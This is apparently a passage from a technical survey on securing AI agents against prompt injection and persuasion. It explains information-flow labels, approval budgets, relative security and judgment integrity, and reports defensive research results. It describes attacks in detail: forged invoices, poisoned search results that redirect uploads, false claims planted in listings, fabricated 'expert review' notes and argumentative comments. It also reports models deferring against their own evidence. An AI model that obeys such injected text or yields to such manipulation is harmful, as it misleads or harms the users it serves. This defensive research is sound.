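When a task depends on untrusted content, an agent can also ask a person for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies made secure agents look worse than they are. Those studies found that security policies reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. However, they allowed the secure agent no approvals and compared it with an undefended agent that could act as if a person had approved everything. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals.

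Prudentia is an agent that builds on FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time and keeps untrusted results hidden in variables. A FIDES agent may open a variable, but after that its consequential actions need approval. Prudentia's planner takes these rules into account and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs permission for every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals.

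Agents depend on approvals more for some tasks than for others. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a secure command line for agents, reports that completion of knowledge tasks fell from 88.2% to 58.8% when the system denied every approval request. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and system tasks, completion fell only from 67.8% to 61.8%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a text instead of an action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but it marks the whole email as trusted for everything that follows. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in the email and the user doesn't notice, the approval covers that job too.

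## Tracking which sources influenced a value

With a fixed plan, a forged invoice can't add a payment, but its account number still goes into the payment that the user asked for. To block that payment, the host software needs a record that the number came from a stranger's email. Under information-flow control, the software keeps this record by labeling each value as it arrives and computing a new label whenever the agent combines values. It checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

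### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A set of labels needs an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to", and a rule for combining two labels, written ⊔. The simplest set for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may go only where the policy accepts it. A result takes the least trusted label among its inputs, so

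T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U.

Richer labels follow the same rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list everyone who could have written a value. When two values combine, the new label includes everyone on either list. For secrecy, a label lists everyone who may read a value, and the combined label keeps only the people on both lists.

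The table uses the two integrity labels to follow the invoice payment, assuming that only employees can write to the firm's order system and supplier register.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The user's request | T |
| Total ordered | The order system | T |
| Total billed | The emailed invoice | U |
| Account number on the invoice | The emailed invoice | U |
| Whether the totals match | Both totals | T ⊔ U = U |
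| Account number on the register | The register and the supplier's name | T ⊔ T = T |

If the policy for the payment tool requires a trusted account number, the software refuses the number on the invoice and accepts the one on the register. It doesn't check whether the invoice looks genuine, so an honest supplier's number read from the same kind of email gets the same label and is also refused.

The decision to pay needs a label too, because it depends on whether the totals match. Without one, a program could turn untrusted data into trusted data by testing it, for example by setting a trusted value to 1 whenever the invoice contains a 1. Strict systems therefore add the label of a condition to everything the program does in the branch that follows. The invoice payment is then untrusted even if the account number and the amount both come from the firm's own records.

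### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what this kind of tracking should achieve. Under noninterference, nothing that one group of users does can affect what another group sees. For integrity, the first group is everyone who can write untrusted data. Let *x* ≈ *x′* mean that two sets of inputs agree on everything trusted. A program *P* has noninterference if, for all such inputs,

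*x* ≈ *x′* implies *P*(*x*) ≈ *P*(*x′*).

If an attacker changes only the invoice, every trusted output has to stay the same.

A language model can give different replies to the same input, so for agents the definition has to compare probabilities. Garby and colleagues define it this way for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and have a computer-checked proof that every LLMbda program satisfies their definition. The one exception is that untrusted data may affect whether a program finishes, because the software stops programs that are about to break a rule. If a program fails to finish with probability *d₁* on one set of inputs and *d₂* on the other, the two distributions of trusted outputs can differ by at most (*d₁* + *d₂*)/2. For example, if a program always finishes on one invoice but fails to finish one time in ten on another, the limit is 0.05.

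The proof is useful because tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, which also tracks where values come from, treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into text. They also found a leak through a branch that the program doesn't take. For example, a program starts with two public flags, both set to "yes". If a customer's secret balance is above some threshold, it changes the first flag to "no". If the first flag is still "yes", it changes the second to "no". The second flag ends as "yes" only for customers above the threshold. For those customers the program never changed the second flag, so CaMeL leaves it marked as public, and the program can reveal it to anyone. LLMbda halts a program that tries to change public information in a branch that depends on a secret.

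### One email makes everything untrusted

In ordinary software, a tracker can record which inputs each instruction uses. A language model computes every word of its output from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell which earlier words mattered, so the only safe label for its output is the combined label of everything in the context. Once the model has read one email, every tool call it writes is untrusted, including calls unrelated to the email. This is Biba's low-water mark policy again, and it has the same drawback, which is that the agent soon loses access to the tools it needs.

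Costa and colleagues measured the drop in task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and includes their own agent, FIDES, which tries to avoid the problem.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
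| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent did no worse on travel tasks with the checks, because the policy lets many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no secret leaks.

### Hiding untrusted values in FIDES

FIDES, which the approval-saving agent Prudentia builds on, keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the context's label. If adding a part would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see an email's trusted timestamp but only variable names in place of the subject and body. If the planner opens a variable, its context takes on the lower label.

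As long as the variables stay closed, the arguments of a tool call can have different labels from the call itself. If the user asks the agent to send a manager a summary of an email, the planner chooses the mail tool and the recipient in a trusted context, and only the summary text is untrusted. A policy can allow this call and still refuse a payment to an untrusted account number.

When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, which FIDES records in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information from the untrusted text, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A policy could accept a yes-or-no answer about whether an email contains a meeting request but refuse free text from the same email. However, one bit is enough to cause a wrongful payment if the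 model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether an overcharging supplier's invoice matches the order.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without these restricted answers, which they found most AgentDojo tasks don't need. One of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 times against FIDES without checks. With checks, it never succeeded against either. This result is more convincing than the same result from a detector, because a cleverer attack text would not have changed the labels. However, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted only if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and a company labelling its own tools has no such list of attacks to work from.

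One banking task shows how much depends on those choices. The user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the planner the amounts and dates, which were labeled as trusted even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. The planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, without breaking any rule.

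When both agents ran with checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, averaged over the four areas, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's stronger o1 model. With GPT-4o, it still completed far fewer tasks than an ordinary agent without checks. Some of the loss came from the model confusing variable names. The rest was intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks payments once the planner has read the file. Paying an emailed invoice is the same kind of task.

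FIDES also enforces a weaker rule than noninterference when it protects secrets. It tracks secrets that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference impractical here because it would block almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything confidential.

### Labels for files and commands

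A tool such as "send email" has a predictable effect, but many agents also use a shell, where one command can start several programs that open files and contact websites. *Flowsh* extends labels to this setting by watching what each command does. When a command opens a file or connects to a server, the software adds that source's label to the command's own. Any file the command changes gets the resulting label and keeps it in later sessions. The software checks file changes before applying them and network requests before they leave the computer.

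The researchers tested this with GPT-6.2 Sol, assuming that once an attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. With nobody available to approve exceptions, none of 40 attacks succeeded, while all 51 succeeded in a sandbox that allowed every operation. The result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

When a person could approve exceptions, the agent with labels needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task. An agent in the permissive sandbox, which had to ask about every action the sandbox couldn't guarantee to be safe, needed 6.7. On programming and system tasks, the figures were 0.4 and 9.7. The agent with labels completed fewer tasks, 88% against 96% of the office tasks and 68% against 78% of the programming and system tasks.

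Labels also show which office tasks the agent does less well when nobody can approve anything. The agent succeeded in all 24 runs that needed only trusted data or only public data, but in 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and confidential data. Checking a stranger's invoice against a confidential order requires both untrusted and confidential data.

Some of the lost work comes from coarse labels. Flowsh treats a file as read if a command merely opens it. It also gives everything from one server the same label, so a maintainer's instructions on GitHub are no more trusted than a stranger's comment.

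### Finding out which source mattered

A context label records everything that could have influenced an action. NeuroTaint, a program Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, tries to identify what did influence it by examining the agent's log after the task. It first looks for text from an untrusted source, including partial copies and paraphrases, in the arguments of a later tool call. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

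The second test is for sources that change what the agent does without their words appearing in its output. In one example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send all findings to a certain web address before doing anything else. The agent then calls an upload tool it would not otherwise have used and sends its own research notes.

Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios, half of which involved real influence. Based on its reported precision and recall, NeuroTaint found about 187 of the 200 real cases and raised about 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

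The comparison is unfair to FIDES, which Cai and colleagues treat as a detector that looks for known paths between tools. In the published design, a planner that has read the poisoned search result is working in an untrusted context. The software would therefore refuse the redirected upload, which Cai and colleagues report that FIDES misses, if the policy counts the upload as consequential, whether or not the search result caused the call. NeuroTaint gives a more precise answer about what caused a call, which is useful for investigating an incident. But it gives that answer only after the money has been sent, and 13 misses in 200 would be too many for a system that guards payments.

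### Endorsement

Strict noninterference forbids the invoice task. The user wants the agent to pay only if the invoice matches the order, so the invoice has to influence the payment. A useful agent needs exceptions, and endorsement makes them explicit.

In LLMbda, a program endorses a value with a specific command that changes the value's label from untrusted to trusted, so a reviewer can find every endorsement by reading the program. Garby and colleagues also proved that secrets don't reach public outputs, whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses.

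The researchers tested endorsement with an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's simulated bank. The model writes a program for the task, including any endorsements, before it sees real data. It first tries out code on an artificial copy of the bank, where all data counts as trusted, so it can use error messages without making the final program untrusted. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs when it could endorse values and 30 when it couldn't.

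Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. About two-thirds of the runs were easy to defend because the attack needed a tool that the program would never call, and a fixed plan stops such attacks without any labels. Both successes were among the 423 harder runs. They came from the same combination, the forged invoice, in which the user asks the agent to pay as a file instructs and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the software blocks the forgery but also the honest version of the task. Garby and colleagues regard this case as beyond what information-flow control can solve, and CaMeL's developers exclude it from the attacks they try to stop.

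An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. For example, confirming that an account number has the right number of digits does not show who owns the account. In Randori, the model that writes the program decides what to endorse, and nothing prevents it from endorsing values too readily.

Secrets need a similar exception, called declassification, a deliberate decision to release them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) places the release check outside the agent's context, where the person requesting the data can't argue with it. In one of the paper's attacks, someone invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent includes confidential information without treating the invitation as a request for it. The check reduced leaks in that attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Its last step still relies on a model's judgement, because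 labels alone can't show whether a reworded sentence reveals a diagnosis.

### An agent that never obeys

Declassification normally requires someone to write down what each task may release. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a criterion that needs no such list. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. Whatever the reference agent would reveal counts as part of the task.

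In Dongol's first example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that contains a command to send the calendar but no meeting request, and the assistant obeys. The assistant violates noninterference even when it answers genuine requests, because its replies depend on Alice's private data. It satisfies relative security, even though the attacker's command worked, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by requesting a meeting.

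In the second example, the assistant also holds a password reset code from another task, and the injected command tells it to include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so this assistant does not satisfy relative security.

Formally, a leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same text but sees different results, where the user's secrets are *s₁* in one run and *s₂* in the other. An agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, the reference agent also has a leak between *s₁* and *s₂* from the same starting memory. The attacker may send the reference agent a different text, so a leak caused by the injected command is allowed if a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent leak between the same two secrets.

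This freedom weakens the basic definition. Suppose an agent's task is to tell anyone whether their guess at a four-digit PIN is correct. For any two PINs, some guess gets a different answer for each. Under the definition, an injection that makes the agent send the whole PIN therefore adds no new leak, even though the attacker would otherwise have needed thousands of guesses. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out by requiring the reference agent's input to depend only on what the attacker sent, not on the secrets.

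### Taking the tools away

Dongol then proves that a simple rule is enough for both versions. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. The agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the software silently refuses it and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same, so the attacker sees the same messages from both.

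If the software revokes the mail tool only after the agent has read an email and then a secret, a command injected through the email can make the agent send the secret first. Revoking the tool after the email but before the secret also fails if the agent already holds private data from an earlier session. Restoring a tool is just as risky while the old email is still in the context. A variant of the rule lets the software restore tools, but only in a fresh session, after clearing everything the model retained from untrusted text.

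The rule amounts to the label checks that cut the share of Slack tasks the ordinary agent completed from 93.3% to 20%. Relative security doesn't measure that loss, because the reference agent loses the same tools, so even an agent that can do nothing is relatively secure.

Isabelle, a proof-checking program, has verified the theorem, so any doubts concern its assumptions. The theorem assumes that each injection causes at most one tool call. The model may obey the injection at any moment and put any secret into that call, but when it obeys can't depend on a secret or an earlier refusal. Real models take both as input, and either might affect when they obey. The theorem also assumes that all tool calls pass through the software and that the attacker can't see refusals. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and the definition excludes leaks that consist only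 of a difference in the number of messages.

The framework also leaves out many agents in use. It requires a plan fixed before the agent first reads untrusted content, which excludes agents whose model picks each step as it goes. It also excludes groups of agents, tools that have been tampered with, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

Relative security is mainly about leaks rather than wrong actions, and Dongol explicitly excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. If a hidden command in an invoice makes the agent pay a fixed sum to a thief, the payment is the same whatever the firm's secrets are, so it isn't a leak. Revoking the payment tool would still stop the payment, but the theorem doesn't cover that benefit. A similar comparison between the agent's actions and the reference agent's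 could detect the extra payment, because the reference agent wouldn't make it. But it would miss a forged account number, because the reference agent would copy that too.

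## Persuading an agent without giving it an order

A supplier that has billed 10% too much might write on its invoice that the customer's finance team has already checked it. This statement contains no command, and it really does come from the supplier. If the user has asked only whether the invoice matches the order, the agent replies without making a payment, so a rule about payments wouldn't block anything. A label would correctly mark the reply as untrusted, but the reply could still be wrong. If the model has to judge the invoice, a fixed plan can't stop the model from reading it.

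### The condition and its gaps

Qu and colleagues express judgment integrity as an equation:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*) for every task-irrelevant *δ*.

Here *q* is the user's request, such as "does this invoice match the order?", and *d* is the untrusted material the agent must read to answer it. The attacker adds *δ* to this material, producing *d* ⊕ *δ*. *J* is the agent's decision, which might be a yes or no, a score or a ranking. An addition is task-irrelevant if it wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer.

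The equation compares the agent's decision with the one it would otherwise have made, so it doesn't test whether either is right. An agent that approves every invoice satisfies it. The equation can also rule out an improvement. Suppose the agent misreads the bill and someone's comment points out the mistake. The comment doesn't change the correct answer, so it counts as task-irrelevant, and the equation requires the agent to keep its wrong answer. A better condition would be that irrelevant additions never turn a right decision into a wrong one, and several of the experiments below measure this.

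*J* also covers only the outcome, so the equation would miss a case Wang and colleagues observed, in which search agents reached the right answer by relying on a forged page. Many models give varying answers to identical text, so a practical test has to compare repeated runs.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Praise inserted in a paper under review is the easiest case. It doesn't change the paper's experiments, so the score should stay the same.

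A seller's claim that a rival product has been discontinued raises the same difficulty as a forged account number. The claim is relevant only if it is true, so an agent that can't check it can't tell whether the equation applies.

True statements can mislead by being selective. A supplier might say that an auditor found no errors in its invoices last year, and leave out the errors the auditor found in every earlier year. The audit history is irrelevant to whether today's bill matches the order, but it matters when deciding whether to keep using the supplier. In that decision, the harm comes from the omission, which the equation doesn't cover because *δ* is something added.

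The relevance of the note about the finance team depends on who wrote it. The user may well want the agent to rely on the note if the finance team wrote it, but the same words are worthless as evidence if they came from the supplier.

Qu and colleagues address the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. They concede that it is harder to formalise than rules about tool calls, because software can check a tool call against a policy. They argue that this is a reason to define it explicitly, since existing defences overlook the problem. That is a good reason to name the property, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular sentence is relevant.

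Two later papers make that decision by looking at who is speaking. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) addresses where to draw the line between manipulation and ordinary marketing, a question that Nestaas and colleagues left open in their work on AI search. It bases the distinction on "standing". A seller has standing to describe its own product but not to declare a competitor's product obsolete, unless the platform has given it authority over that kind of claim. Software can look up who owns the competing product, whereas finding out whether it is obsolete could take days of research.

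*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) divides sources into those authorised to supply the facts of a case and those that are not. A change of decision is legitimate only if an authorised source changed the facts, and any other change is manipulation. Under this rule, the note counts if it comes from the finance team's own system but not if it comes in the supplier's email. The drawback is that an outsider's accurate warning has no effect until an authorised source repeats it.

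### Claims planted in listings

Louck and colleagues asked agents to choose between two software packages. The description of the attacker's package contained a false sentence about the other package, for example that its developers had frozen it and that the attacker's package was its successor. In the paper's main example, the other package had a release 14 months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads. Two models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, chose the attacker's package in 131 of 144 decisions combined. When other models had to call an installation tool, Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's package in 43 of 72 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

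*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) showed that a seller can steer agents without putting anything false in the listing. The seller states that the product contains no "blizyester", a substance the researchers invented. An agent that looks up the word finds fabricated pages linking it to dementia, and then judges every product without that statement less favourably.

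The researchers had eight commercial models rank sets of seven real listings, one of which had been altered to carry such an assurance. They supplied the fabricated page themselves, either as a search result after the listings or in the user's message before them. The table shows how often the altered listing ranked in the top two, averaged over the models. A random ranking would put it there 29% of the time.

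| Listings | Assurance only | Fabricated page as a search result | Fabricated page in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the page was a search result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories, while the GPT-5.4 and Grok models often ranked the altered listing no higher than without the attack. The last column is an upper bound, but it also resembles what might happen if a user pasted in the page.

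In a separate test, the Claude models usually chose to search for the invented term. The researchers didn't test whether a real search engine would return an attacker's pages, although an invented word has no competing results.

Davidson and colleagues examined 1,600 of the explanations that models gave for their rankings after seeing the search result, and only 2.1% identified an attempt to manipulate them. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, at 6–10% depending on the category. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether the page was genuine, seven of the eight models called it fake in at least 98% of trials. Opus 4.8 once described the page as fabricated during the task and still promoted the product. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference.

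Telling agents to distrust unfamiliar terms would cause other errors, because the models could barely distinguish the invented concepts from real ones that first appeared in 2026. They scored between 0.56 and 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed the listing policies of 15 platforms for products, jobs and rentals. All 15 require sellers to be truthful about their own offering, but none forbids content designed to steer an AI agent.

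### Confident and hesitant papers

Automated peer review lets researchers test the effect of tone separately from that of facts. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference in a confident style and in a hesitant one, with instructions to preserve the science. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

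| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

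All six reviewers preferred the confident versions. The reviewers in the last two rows scored nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold, so their accept and reject decisions look more reassuring than they should. They are close to the agent that approves every invoice. Gemini's decisions changed often in both directions, probably because its scores vary a lot even when it reviews the same text twice.

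The results are stronger evidence that hesitant wording lowers scores than that confident wording raises them. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6. All six reviewers scored the hesitant versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. An author with an ordinary style would therefore gain less from a confident rewrite than the table suggests.

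Hedging can also change what a claim says, since "may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "reduces errors". Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the scope of each claim, but the hesitant versions scored lowest on an automated check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1. Some may have scored lower because the hedging did change the claim.

Wording changes that carry no such signal seem to matter less. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), model judges had to find the step where an agent went wrong. After a model paraphrased the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's correct answers went from 174 to 178 out of 285, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 167 to 168.

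### "An expert has already checked this"

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the supplier's note. The judges were models that decided whether another agent had completed a task, and they had tools for checking, such as querying the database that the agent had changed. Each judge first gave a verdict, taken as the majority of three runs. It then ran three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

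The judges usually had enough evidence to avoid the error. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. Deferring despite having the right evidence accounted for 67% of the harmful changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% with Claude Opus 4.7. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon. The two Claude judges were also more likely to defer after longer investigations, though those cases may simply have been harder.

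In tests on Sonnet 4.6, a note had more effect when it asserted a fault than when it asked the judge to look for it, when it gave an expert's opinion rather than an earlier AI judge's, and when it used "definitely" rather than "might". But even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

A supplier's note would probably do less damage than these figures suggest. The false note worked best in the operator's instructions or in a message at the end. It had about half the effect in the middle of the record, which is where an agent would read an invoice. A supplier also wants approval, and on four of the five sets of tasks it was harder to make a judge approve bad work than reject good work.

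### Arguments that add no facts

When an agent believes a planted claim or a false note, it is at least responding to new information that looks like evidence. Wang, Chi and Jiang tested whether argument alone could change what decision models decide. These models return only a probability, a choice or a score. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, rarely follows injected instructions. In an earlier study, such instructions steered only 1.8% of its decisions to the attacker's target.

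The attack, called LEVER, adds as many as ten short comments, each labelled as external. One language model writes comments that reinterpret the facts, propose a new reasoning step, reframe the criterion or argue for a wrong answer. A second model discards any comment that contains a new fact, a command or a claim of authority. The software then builds on whichever comments moved the decision furthest. In one example, a sarcastic review called a film "best enjoyed by frat boys", and two comments presenting this as praise moved Jev's rating from negative to neutral.

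LEVER reversed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%), and an independent check confirmed that the comments in 65 of those cases followed the rules. It reversed 47–67% of the correct decisions of five other models. This is the most direct test so far of the equation from Qu and colleagues, because comments that add no facts can't have changed the right answer. The attack had favorable conditions, though, including knowledge of the correct decision and up to 100 queries per case.

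Jev was most vulnerable when it had to weigh up a long story. Attacks had a confirmed success rate of 60% there, compared with 18% on yes-or-no questions about a short passage. Comments that reframed the criterion were the most effective kind, which suggests that a more precise question would be harder for an attacker to reinterpret.

### Fixing the criteria first

The experiments on package selection support this, up to a point. When Louck and colleagues told the agent to choose the package that was "actively maintained", it went along with the false sentence in all 72 decisions. When they told it to go by the release date and a deprecation flag, both visible in the listing, it still did so in 45. In one reply, the agent quoted the dates correctly and then chose the older package because the description called it the successor.

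Their shopping tests showed a larger difference. In a set of scenarios from an earlier study, sellers made a claim the agent couldn't check, that a cheaper rival had been discontinued, and 39 of 75 decisions changed. When the criterion was a star rating shown in the listing, arguments about what the rating meant changed only 4 of 59 decisions.

Developers can also replace one overall judgement with a checklist of specific questions. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, attached a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two answers. The note reversed fewer than 5% of correct verdicts for five decision models, but 17% to 49% for nine others. Asking a series of specific questions about each answer lowered the rate for eight of those nine. Such a note is closer to an injected instruction than to an argument, so the result may not apply to subtler persuasion.

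Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that a checklist did little against the false expert. They also measured how often the note corrected a wrong verdict.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| A guide to careful checking, based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
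| A checklist requiring evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass to audit verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The single line worked best, but whoever wrote it knew which attack to expect. The line also removed more than half of the corrections. This loss may be smaller than it appears, because only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, and most of the rest also came from deference to the note.

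For the invoice, the strongest fixed criterion is a line of ordinary code that compares the two totals, as in the CaMeL example. But many questions, such as whether a paper is good, can't be answered by comparing numbers.

### Taking out the persuasion

Another approach is to rewrite the evidence in neutral language before the agent judges it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model rewrites each complaint in a plain, polite and chronological style, but must keep every fact, claim and request, along with how certain the writer was. A variant rewrites each complaint in three standard styles and averages the decisions. This could reduce the effect of tone, but the supplier's note would still reach the agent, because the model has to keep claims.

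Rewriting can also introduce errors that are hard to spot. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice when an edit alters a claim, for example by changing "often" to "always". Depending on the model, the judges wrongly approved the same alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. So when one model rewrites a text, a second model may be a poor check on whether the meaning has changed.

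Louck and colleagues remove only sentences that the speaker has no standing to make. They compared this with gentler treatments on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Treatment | Attacks that succeeded, of 72 | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher as the speaker | 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that descriptions are unverified | 51 | 9.3% |
| Mark the sentence and say it must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
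| Delete the sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| Delete the whole description | 0 | 21.0% |

Telling the agent who had made a claim had no effect. The agent would repeat that the publisher had said its rival was retired, and then reason as though the rival had been retired. Telling the model where a claim came from isn't enough, so the software has to act on that information.

The researchers recommend deleting a sentence only when a separate check finds a claim about a competitor. That check flagged 0.9% of honest pairs of listings. With it in place, the defence stopped 130 of the 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. The defence doesn't stop sellers from lying about their own products, since they are entitled to describe them. It also relies on a language model to find the claims, and an early version of the tool that located sentences for deletion carried out a task written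 in the text it was examining.

### Comparing decisions on altered copies

Developers can test whether the equation holds by running the agent on the original material and on a copy with an irrelevant change, then comparing the decisions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend doing this with AI reviewers before anyone relies on them. A failure is informative if the change really was irrelevant. A pass doesn't show that the equation holds for every irrelevant change, because developers can test only the changes they think of. For example, a developer who had tried only neutral paraphrases might have missed the effect of confident wording.

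Wang, Chi and Jiang apply the same idea to each decision at run time, and prove a guarantee for it. Their Provenance Gate has the model decide using only the original record and any later material from authorised sources, and returns that decision. If including material added by outsiders changes the decision, the software reports the difference but doesn't act on it. If the later authorised material changes the decision, the model must also classify that material as altering the facts or the rule for deciding, and a person reviews any change to the rule.

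The gate's output depends only on *s₀*, *A* and the question, so nothing an attacker writes in *U* can affect it. This is noninterference applied to a judgement. The argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the software correctly labels who wrote each entry. The output can still be wrong if the model misjudges the trusted material.

In the tests, the gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev. This was guaranteed because there was no authorised material, so the gate returned the decision made before the comments arrived. A small set of controls was more useful. The gate let through all the legitimate changes of facts with Jev, but wrongly held back 45.5% of them with the weakest model.

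The gate suits decisions that an agent can make without the outsiders' text, such as rating a film review that strangers have commented on. It can't protect a reviewer from the paper's author, because the paper is the record. It could exclude a comment added to the invoice later, but not a line in the invoice itself. If the software removed the whole invoice, the agent would have nothing to compare with the order.

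### Judging sources separately

When there are many sources, the agent can score each one without seeing the others and then combine the scores. If it takes the median and an attacker wrote fewer than half of the reviews, the result stays within the range of the genuine scores. For example, if five genuine reviews score from 6 to 8 and an attacker adds four zeros, the median drops to 6, the lowest genuine score.

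This bound holds only if the attacker's text cannot affect the genuine scores, so each review must be scored in its own context. Like RobustRAG, it also requires the attacker's texts to be a minority, which is hard to guarantee on an open website. Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent that reports median scores this way. Scoring rival products in separate contexts should similarly prevent one seller's description from lowering another's score, though sellers could still exaggerate the merits of their own products.

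Combining several verdicts on the same text doesn't give this protection. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a way to combine verdicts from differently worded instructions. A reduced version achieves 86% of the full method's stability with about twice the computation of a single verdict, compared with five times for the full method. This makes a judge less sensitive to how the operator phrases the question, but any misleading sentence in the evidence is still present for every verdict.

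A panel of different models has a similar weakness if the models share a bias. *VoirDire* (2026) calibrates such panels by comparing their scores for an answer with their scores for a copy that has richer formatting or added references. Some copies also rephrase or expand the answer, so a higher score may sometimes be fair.

Taking the median or using a panel of judges doesn't help much with the overcharging supplier, because the same author wrote every line of the invoice and every judge would read the same note.

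## Memory and summaries that carry an attack forward

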